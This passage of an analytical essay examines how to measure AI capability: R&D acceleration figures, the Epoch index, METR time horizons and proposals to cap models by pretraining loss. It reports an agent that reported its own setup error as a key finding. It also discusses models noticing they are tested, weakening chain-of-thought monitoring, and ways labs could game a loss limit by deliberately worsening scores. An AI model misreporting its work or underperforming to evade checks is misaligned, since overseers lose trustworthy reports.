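Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested the link between people and ideas over a million years, compared with the decades covered by Bloom and colleagues. His model assumes that technology is nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an invention without using it up, so a larger population produces more inventions for everybody. It also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that before modern times better technology mainly allowed the land to support more people. Under these assumptions, the size of a population indicates its level of technology. More people make more inventions, which allow the land to feed more people, so population should grow at a percentage rate proportional to its size.

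DeLong reproduces estimates based largely on Kremer's work, from which one can calculate the growth rates:

| Period | Population at the start | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to 1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1750 | 425 million | 0.21% |
| 1750 to 1850 | 720 million | 0.51% |
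| 1850 to 1950 | 1.2 billion | 0.73% |

The fit is rough. Growth slowed in the first millennium AD, although the population had more than tripled in the previous one. The early figures are also partly guesswork because they predate censuses. But over the whole period, larger populations grew much faster.

Kremer's second test compared the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from one another after the last ice age. Kremer found that regions with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. This agrees with Henrich's account of Tasmania, but it rests on a handful of places that also differed in crops, animals and climate.

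The link between technology and population broke in the twentieth century, when richer people began to have fewer children. If the growth rate had stayed in the same proportion to population size as it was from 1850 to 1950, a population of 8 billion would be growing by more than 3 percent a year. The actual rate is below 1 percent. AI could restore the link in a different form, because a company can spend the profits from better technology on more chips to run more AI researchers. Kremer's model explains a very long acceleration by population size alone, with no increase in individual ability, so accelerating output is not evidence that individual minds have improved.

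### AI-written code and the speed of AI research

If AI speeds up research, the effect should appear early at the companies that build it. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes over 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code. Changes with about 75 percent AI involvement rose from 44 percent of all code changes in April 2026 to 91 percent in September.

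Yet in October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported as a main finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. About 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that Google credited the new model's above-trend score to more computation and investment in the organization.

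Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of the lab in August, gave a different emphasis in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. By then Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. In Stephen Morris's Financial Times interview (2026), which Al Bayan published in Arabic, he also credited investments the lab had chosen six or seven months earlier. He had a reason to sound confident, because Google's parent company had lost half a trillion dollars in market value in one day in October when investors reacted to its spending on AI.

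The report and the interview may both be right. The interview covers later models, and faster releases need not mean faster gains in capability. Jones's equation suggests another explanation. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab needs growing research input just to keep a steady pace, and AI may have supplied the increase. In that case, AI would have contributed a lot even though the index rose at a steady pace. Neither source shows how fast the index would have risen without AI's help, which one would need to know to settle the question.

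A large gain in one task can also produce only a small gain in the whole job. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that Google completed one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. Dubach, who collects productivity research on a personal blog, puts writing code at 25 to 35 percent of software development. If writing code takes 30 percent of the time and becomes six times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.33 times as fast.

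At OpenAI, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday in the research organization. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, rightly warns that this figure measures running time, not discoveries. Even if an agent's day were worth a person's, total labour would be 4.1 times human labour alone, and with λ at 0.5, research input would only about double.

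OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, and the company thinks agents are meaningfully speeding up progress. But it expects the overall pace of research to increase less than coding speed or the number of experiments, because research has many bottlenecks. OpenAI's November follow-up lists lines of code and experiments under outputs, alongside an index of model capability. Of these, only the index measures results, since a lab can write more code and run more experiments without building a better model.

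OpenAI's agents also perform unevenly across tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75 percent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs the models. Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, so they could produce more results without producing more per dollar.

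In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. METR, an evaluation group, had much better access to a company's own data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot yet check the most important numbers.

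### Measured gains and forecasts for the whole economy

Most measurements of AI's effect on productivity cover single tasks or firms. Dubach cites a randomized trial from 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI while believing they were 20 percent faster. The models in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown probably is too, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. Dubach also reports that teams with high AI adoption merged 98 percent more code changes but spent 91 percent longer reviewing them. For whole organizations, he reports that six research efforts converge on productivity gains of about 10 percent.

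A firm's gain from AI does not carry over directly to GDP, where AI at first shows up mostly as construction. Google's parent company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and national accounts count data centres as investment whether or not the AI they run is useful.

Forecasts differ mainly in how much work they expect AI to take over. Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. In rounded form, his sum is

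20% of tasks exposed to AI × 23% of those worth automating × 14.4% saved on costs = 0.66%

The 23 percent came from a study of what computer vision cost at the time, and AI has since become much cheaper and more capable. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would raise productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year over a decade, assuming wide adoption and new jobs for most displaced workers. That would make productivity 16 percent higher by the end of the decade. Acemoglu's formula would give the same 16 percent if its three inputs were 50, 80 and 40 percent, although he forecast TFP and Goldman Sachs forecast output per worker.

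Other economists have modelled explosive growth, which the researcher Tom Davidson defines as more than 30 percent a year. It requires AI and robots to replace people in nearly all tasks, including research and physical work, so that the economy can build its own workers. If even a few essential tasks stay slow, they come to dominate costs, as nursing did, and growth is much lower.

### Late effects and unused abilities

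Economic output reflects how a civilization uses its abilities, often long after it acquires them. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s. At first, factory owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. An economist who used output to measure electrical knowledge in 1900 would have missed most of it.

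Economic output doesn't reflect some abilities because nobody has a reason to use them. National accounts usually value a public fire brigade at what it costs to run, so in a year without fires, an excellent brigade and a poor one with the same budget add the same amount to GDP. Similarly, the accounts record an AI model that a company has trained but not released at roughly what it cost to build. Two such models that cost the same would add the same amount, even if one could design a vaccine in a day and the other could barely write a letter.

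## Reading intelligence from problems solved

A test measures a model's ability whether or not customers pay for it, so giving the two unreleased models the same problems would show which one could design a vaccine. But a single benchmark covers few skills, and it can't distinguish the best models once they get nearly everything right. Two research groups have tried to make a measure that stays useful for longer. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and METR rates tasks by how many hours they take people.

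### How separate tests become one score

A school that compares pupils who sat different exam papers has to allow for some papers being harder. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a statistical method that educational testers developed for this purpose, called item response theory. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
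- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Above and below that point, the slope matters. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty (145.4) as ARC-AGI, the visual puzzles on which o3 did so well in 2024, but a much gentler slope:

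| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores, so nobody sets the difficulties by hand. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that lets the program also give a range of plausible values for each model.

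Old and new tests can be compared only because some models took both. In an older version of the data, which Epoch AI published with a guide to interpreting the index, LLaMA-7B from February 2023 scored 11 percent on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. GPT-5 scored 87 percent on a mock mathematics competition and 25 percent on FrontierMath, whose problems are much harder. The two models share none of these tests, but GPT-4 connects them because it took both the arithmetic test, where it scored 92 percent, and the mock competition, where it scored 1 percent.

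That connection is weak, because the five models that took both the arithmetic and the competition all scored at least 82 percent on one and at most 7 percent on the other. Small errors matter most at these extremes. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, going from 50 to 51 percent adds about a fifth of an ECI point, while going from 1 to 2 percent adds more than 3 points. With only these three tests, the measured distance between 2023 and 2025 would depend heavily on a few lucky or unlucky answers. The other 36 benchmarks in the data help fill the gap.

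The results are at least orderly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that capability rose in a roughly straight line over time, even though the calculation uses no information about dates or computing power.

### What a difference in points means

Epoch AI fixed the ECI's scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which is 1.28 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 instead, Astra would score 66, or 2.2 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. The ECI therefore can't show that one model is "N times" as capable as another, and Epoch AI itself calls absolute values meaningless.

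In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same kind of S-shaped curve. If someone stretched the upper part of the scale and adjusted all the curves to match, the predicted scores would be exactly the same, but the second rise would be larger than the first. The models would stay in the same order, so their ranking is more reliable than the gaps between them.

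Even if we accept the gaps between scores as meaningful, the same gain corresponds to different multiples on different measures. A ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, the 36 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra would correspond to a horizon about 150 times as long.

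The index has no maximum, but it needs tests that models still partly fail, so people have to keep writing harder questions as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, so none of these three would count towards the four.

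A single score also hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra is 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index and scores 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, a record when Lee wrote. But it scores 164 on the software benchmarks, where Fable 5.1 scores 167, so a company choosing a model to maintain its software would do better to ignore the general index.

### How long a task an AI can finish

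A time horizon has a more familiar unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent succeeds with a given probability. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each agent's results, which one can write as

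chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours, an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on two-hour tasks when β is 1, but only on half-hour tasks when β is 0.5. The choice of percentage can also change how agents rank. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50 percent horizon in late 2025, but its 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes, shorter than the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

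GPT-5 has a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which means that it succeeds about half the time, on average, at tasks that take people that long. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster.

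METR's tasks limit what it can measure. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, and raised the number that take a person at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. If a model completes most of those 31, METR has few failures from which to estimate the model's limit. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, are unreliable. In an Epoch AI test called MirrorCode, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, which Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer weeks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* cites this result to argue that the field is running out of tests hard enough to show where the best models fail.

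Time horizons are measured in hours, which have a true zero, so one horizon can be twice as long as another. But METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a ratio measured on software tasks may not hold for other work. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. Agents performed substantially worse when METR graded their work as a whole instead.

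A time horizon works even less well for a civilization. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. This makes sense for testing one agent, but civilizations are best at dividing up work, and doing so doesn't lengthen their time horizon. Very long tasks also have no human completion time for comparison. At 2,000 working hours a year, a 100,000-hour task would take one person 50 years.

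### Tied on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the models against the same list of requirements that would apply to a human employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but their work on every task would have been sent back for revision or discarded. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

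A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied for the lead on the ECI, but on Epoch AI's own tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data centre.

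The size of Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra depends on what one counts. Fable 5.2 met 1.26 times as many requirements and missed about half as many, so a person correcting its work would have roughly half as many faults to fix. Neither model produced any finished work, so an employer who wanted only that would see no difference between them.

Models' performance on benchmarks and at work can diverge because benchmark questions usually have answers that are easy to grade. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that require judgment. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's house style but still produced a cluttered graphic, while a human designer drew a simple chart.

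The real-work average will understate progress if the test drops tasks as models master them. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch AI partly automated that task and removed it from the test. If a model scores 100 percent on one task and 60 percent on each of nine others, its average is 64 percent, and removing the mastered task lowers the average to 60 percent.

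The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects that an AI agent completes at least as well as a paid professional did. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. The best agent at the benchmark's release scored 2.5 percent. The top score has therefore risen about sixfold, but that multiple applies only to this collection of projects, and the score can rise at most another 6.3-fold before it reaches 100 percent.

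A different collection of problems can rank a different model first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, but calls it bad at software engineering. The benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. It leaves out government and real estate because it is meant to track the fields where the best models will matter most. That is reasonable for this purpose, but a measure of a whole civilization's intelligence would have to include government.

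### Counting a civilization's solved problems

A civilization can't sit a benchmark, but it leaves a record of the problems it has solved, and AI added quickly to that record in 2026. Genewein and colleagues mention three results on well-known questions in mathematics and computer science:

| What AI produced | When people posed the question | Years open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid | 1934 or 2000 | 92 or 26 |
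| Candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long some logic puzzles take to solve | 1999 | 27 |
| A proposed proof, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum computers' advantage | 2009 | 17 |

The simplest measure is the number of problems solved. By that measure, these three results hardly matter, because an OpenAI model also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. If there were 300 manuscripts with one result each, the three famous results would make up about 1 percent of the total. It is also unclear where one problem ends and another begins, so a mathematician can raise the count by publishing each step of a long proof separately, without proving anything more.

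Weighting problems by years open gives more credit for famous old questions, but the starting date is often debatable. In 1934, Jean Leray studied whether fluid equations can break down, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute put the question, including a version with an outside force, on its list of prize problems. The fluid result makes up 68 percent of the table's total years if counted from 1934, but 37 percent if counted from 2000.

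Scoring solved problems by how many years they were open also penalizes a civilization for solving them quickly. Fermat's Last Theorem took more than 350 years to prove, and the first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year to develop, so the theorem would count for over 350 times as much. Suppose AI clears a backlog of 1,000 problems that had been open for 40 years on average, for a score of 40,000 years. If it solves another 1,000 problems the next year that had each been open for about a year, its score falls by about 97.5 percent, although it may be at least as capable as before.

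Ranking the problems by their consequences, which are what most people care about, would reorder the table again. Engineers who simulate the air around a wing can keep working the same way whatever mathematicians prove about the equations in extreme cases. The Exponential Time Hypothesis matters more to computer scientists, because many of their proofs that a problem has no fast solution assume it. Genewein and colleagues also mention that an AI rewrote Bun, a programming tool with about 500,000 lines of code, in under two weeks. The rewrite settled no open question, but it may affect more people's work than any result in the table.

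But nobody can add up the consequences of a discovery when it is made. In 1640 Fermat stated a small theorem about prime numbers that became part of an important encryption method in 1977. Some discoveries could also turn out to be either helpful or harmful. AI has found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that would let a user gain forbidden privileges. Whether finding each flaw helps or harms depends on whether the maintainers fix it before an attacker uses it.

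### Which problems enter the record

All three ways of counting depend on which problems people try and report. When a company announces that its model has solved ten open problems, it rarely lists all the ones the model attempted, so the success rate is unknown. Companies also have a reason to pick old, famous problems, which bring more publicity and count for more when problems are scored by years open. Scoring by consequences invites a similar bias, since a sponsor can pick problems whose benefits are easy to describe in a press release. A list fixed in advance, such as the Clay Institute's seven prize problems, keeps the failures visible. But seven problems are too few to measure progress, and all are mathematical.

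Easy verification tilts the record in the same direction. A computer program can check a formal proof soon after somebody writes it, whereas a new treatment needs years of trials. The examples of Genewein and colleagues reflect this. Those from mathematics are proofs, many in a form that a computer can check, but those from medicine are contests among AI agents to produce *hypotheses* about new uses for old drugs. Some problems never formally close. The share of people in extreme poverty fell from over a third in 1990 to about a tenth in 2019, and neither a count of solved problems nor one weighted by years open would record this fall. Weighting by consequences would, but somebody would then have to work out how much of the fall was due to problem-solving and how much to other causes, such as good harvests.

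Uneven progress across fields makes the choice among these measures matter more. Suppose a civilization solves 10 problems in mathematics and 10 in medicine one year, then 1,000 in mathematics and 10 in medicine the next. The number of problems it solves per year rises about 50-fold. If the average medical solution has a thousand times the consequences of a mathematical one, the total weighted by consequences rises by only about 10 percent. The 2026 proofs are strong evidence of a leap in mathematics, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports two solved problems in theoretical physics as well. Converting these advances into a multiple for the whole civilization requires a view about how much mathematics is worth.

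### Beating a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues ask which groups of people a system can beat, so they don't have to weight individual solutions. In their imagined contest, the system competes against tens of thousands of experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010, and it should need a year or less. Against 30,000 experts, the system would have to beat 300,000 person-years of work in that time. It has to do this in virtually all fields of human activity, which rules out AlphaFold, a program that is superhuman only at predicting the shapes of proteins.

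Genewein and colleagues require the system to beat the best result that a large group, recruited from all of humanity, could achieve by any division of labour. If one brilliant person would do better alone than in a committee, the system has to beat that person.

The 2010 date prevents the experts from building a superintelligence and giving it the task, and it keeps the standard fixed as people's tools improve. The drawback is that a system could meet the standard without outperforming today's civilization, whose experts already have AI to help them.

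Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative that needs no date. A system would count as superintelligent if it did virtually as well alone as with a large group of people helping. They call this "human obsolescence" and set it aside. It might be much harder to meet, because people may be able to add something to AI for a long time. The name is also misleading, because even if people could add no useful thinking, somebody would still have to use the system for things people find worthwhile.

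Nobody could run the contest directly, because an organizer would have to employ tens of thousands of experts for ten years, on one problem after another, and make them forget everything discovered since 2010. A cheaper substitute would be to train a model only on text from before 2010, give it problems that whole research fields worked on in the following decade, and compare its results with theirs. But the model would have to be far better than any that people could train on so little text, and for many problems it would also need laboratories.

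The 2026 proofs are partial evidence that an AI system meets the standard. Mathematicians failed to settle the fluid question between 2010 and 2020, and an AI system later settled it. But no one has ever had tens of thousands of coordinated experts work on one mathematical problem, so the system beat a much smaller and less coordinated group than the standard requires. Showing that a system falls short is easier. The models in Hong's study did not meet one employer's standard for its own staff on any of the tasks, and a system that does worse than a single competent person at many ordinary tasks can't outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything.

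Even a perfect test would produce only a pass or a fail, so a system that narrowly beats the experts would get the same result as one that solves every problem in an afternoon. The only multiple in the definition, the factor of ten, refers to speed. The definition also doesn't specify how many problems the system must handle at once. The world has about nine million researchers, so 30,000 of them are about a third of 1 percent. A system with enough computing power to replace any research field, but only one at a time, would pass while doing a small part of what civilization does.

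One could try to get a multiple by finding the size of the group that would tie with each system. Suppose one system ties with 30,000 experts and its successor with 60,000. The successor is worth twice as many people, but it supplies only 1.4 times the research input if large groups duplicate work as much as λ = 0.5 implies in Jones's equation. On some tasks, extra people eventually stop helping. If the best timetable that 500 people can devise for a hospital scores 80 out of 100, and no larger group can improve on it, then a system that scores 79 is worth at most 500 people, but no group of any size could tie with one that scores 81. Its equivalent group size would be infinite, much as a task that no individual can do had infinite difficulty on the scale based on the world's population.

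## Using one number to limit AI development

A limit on AI needs only a number that ranks models correctly. It doesn't need a ratio scale, just as a fairground ride can turn away small children with a mark on a post without anyone knowing how many times taller one child is than another. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based largely on one number, pretraining loss. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December that pretraining loss would rank some models wrongly.

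### How to calculate pretraining loss

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text, which produces a base model. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training reinforces the behavior that earned a reward. Pretraining loss is the base model's average error in predicting the next token.

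Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Averaging this over all n tokens of a test text gives the loss, also known as log-perplexity or cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln(p)

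Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token given a probability of 100 percent adds nothing to the sum, one given 50 percent adds 0.69, and one given 1 percent adds 4.6. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

The test text must be new to the model, or the loss would partly measure memorization. OpenAI uses its own unpublished code. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them as saying "we joke that a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

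### OpenAI's case for common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a compressor on a very large dataset, and that most other methods only make use of that intelligence. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a token it gave a high probability takes few bits to record. A million tokens of code would take up about 179 kilobytes at a loss of 0.99 and about 137 kilobytes at a loss of 0.76.

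To support his case, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, although this helps competitors see where the company stands. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, from which one can calculate the perplexity and the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the right token:

| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability | Model or ability |
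|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

AI models gained fluent conversation and then expert-level cybersecurity skills between the first and third rows, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

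Pachocki drew these links between losses and abilities after the fact, and he writes that he doesn't know what will appear in the next window. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on the chart. The chart therefore can't show how dangerous a model with a loss of 0.69 would be. This is a reason for caution as well as doubt because, Pachocki adds, developers may not be testing for the new abilities today.

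The chart can't show how many times smarter the models became either. Loss fell by 23 percent between GPT-3.5 and the mathematics results, while perplexity fell by 21 percent. But no model can reach a loss of zero, because some tokens, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable, are partly arbitrary. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. If it is 0.5, the avoidable part of the loss nearly halved, and if it is 0.7, the avoidable part fell to about a fifth.

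*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central paragraph of the proposal. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He expects today's methods of checking a model's intentions to work less well as loss falls, and models to notice more often that they are being tested. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports a further warning that AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these could outpace improvements in monitoring. Stanciuc points out that Pachocki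 doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, restated the idea in terms of human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want labs to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed people, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The measure they suggest is again perplexity.

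A limit on how far AI may exceed people requires a human score for comparison, and human perplexity is a misleading one. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next token of ordinary web text and found them worse at it than even small language models. By that measure, AI passed humans before ChatGPT existed, when it still could not reliably do school arithmetic. A regulator could easily calculate "twice as far beyond human perplexity" but would learn very little from it about what the model can do to or for people.

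### The same text at 0.80 and 0.625

Labs cut text into tokens differently, and this changes the loss per token even if their models predict equally well. Suppose one model treats "chocolate" as a single token and gives it a 25 percent chance, which adds 1.39 to the total loss. A second model cuts the word into "choco" and "late". It gives "choco" a 25 percent chance and then gives "late" a 100 percent chance, so the two tokens add 1.39 and 0. Both models have a total loss of 1.39 on the word, but the average per token is 1.39 for the first and 0.69 for the second.

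The same happens over a whole page of code:

- Lab A: 250 tokens × 0.80 = 200
- Lab B: 320 tokens × 0.625 = 200

If the labs had agreed on a limit of 0.70 per token, Lab B would already have broken it, while Lab A could continue until its total loss on the page fell to 175. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard. They are right about this part of the problem, since dividing by characters instead of tokens solves it. If the page has 1,000 characters, both labs score 0.2 per character.

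OpenAI's record may have a smaller version of the same fault, since the company changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new method produced 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicted as well as GPT-4 would have scored 0.96 instead of 0.91, and some real progress would not show up in the score.

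The choice of test text is harder to fix. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so Kaplan compares only the slopes of the two curves, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A shared text would need to be one that no lab has trained on, and labs could train on it once they had it. Even an unseen text favours models whose training data resembles it. For this reason, Patel and Han used ten benchmarks instead of loss on a fixed text in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They compared small models trained on combinations of each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. On these benchmarks, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If the same holds for large models, much of a fall in loss reflects changes in training data, and a lab that adds more code to its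 data will improve on a code test whether or not its model gets better at medicine.

### Equal loss, unequal models

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes Pachocki's proposal and answers it with data. He calls loss an excellent research tool, one that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in it as a limit. The most important is that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. oaoage gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

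| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Anthropic's scale and Epoch AI's index both put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. If their points are also the same size, and five points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, o3 can handle tasks about 20 times as long as GPT-4o can. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, with smaller gaps between their scores of 130, 133 and 140.

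GPT-4.5 is the more serious problem for a limit. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped it but allowed o3, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, also points out. So loss doesn't even rank models correctly, which is the one thing a limit requires.

Pachocki could answer that a base model is a starting point, and that reinforcement learning on one with a lower loss would eventually produce a model stronger than o3. According to overfeed.news, he acknowledges that writing out a chain of thought doesn't reduce perplexity. The answer is plausible, but it means the limit would apply to a model's potential rather than its current abilities. A government that wanted to know what a lab could do to its computer networks this month would still have to test the finished model.

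### Raising the loss on purpose

Kaplan also objects that a lab could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. On most AI tests, a lab gains by inflating its score, but under this limit it would gain by doing badly, which is easier.

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70. The lab then makes it always assign a tenth of its probability to a nonsense token and shrink every other probability in proportion. This adds −ln(0.9), or 0.105, to the loss on each correct token, so the model's loss rises to 0.81. But the remaining tokens are still in the same order, so a user who always takes the most likely of them gets the same text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the more extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

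An auditor with access to the model would catch both tricks. Less obvious ones, such as changing the format of the evaluation or leaving certain kinds of code out of the training data, would be harder to tell from ordinary engineering decisions. Davidmanheim nevertheless thinks that pretraining loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, unless a lab deliberately sabotages its score on a known dataset. Labs that would do this are exactly the ones a limit is supposed to restrain, but sabotage is less of a concern if auditors choose the text themselves and keep it secret.

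### More reinforcement learning under a cap

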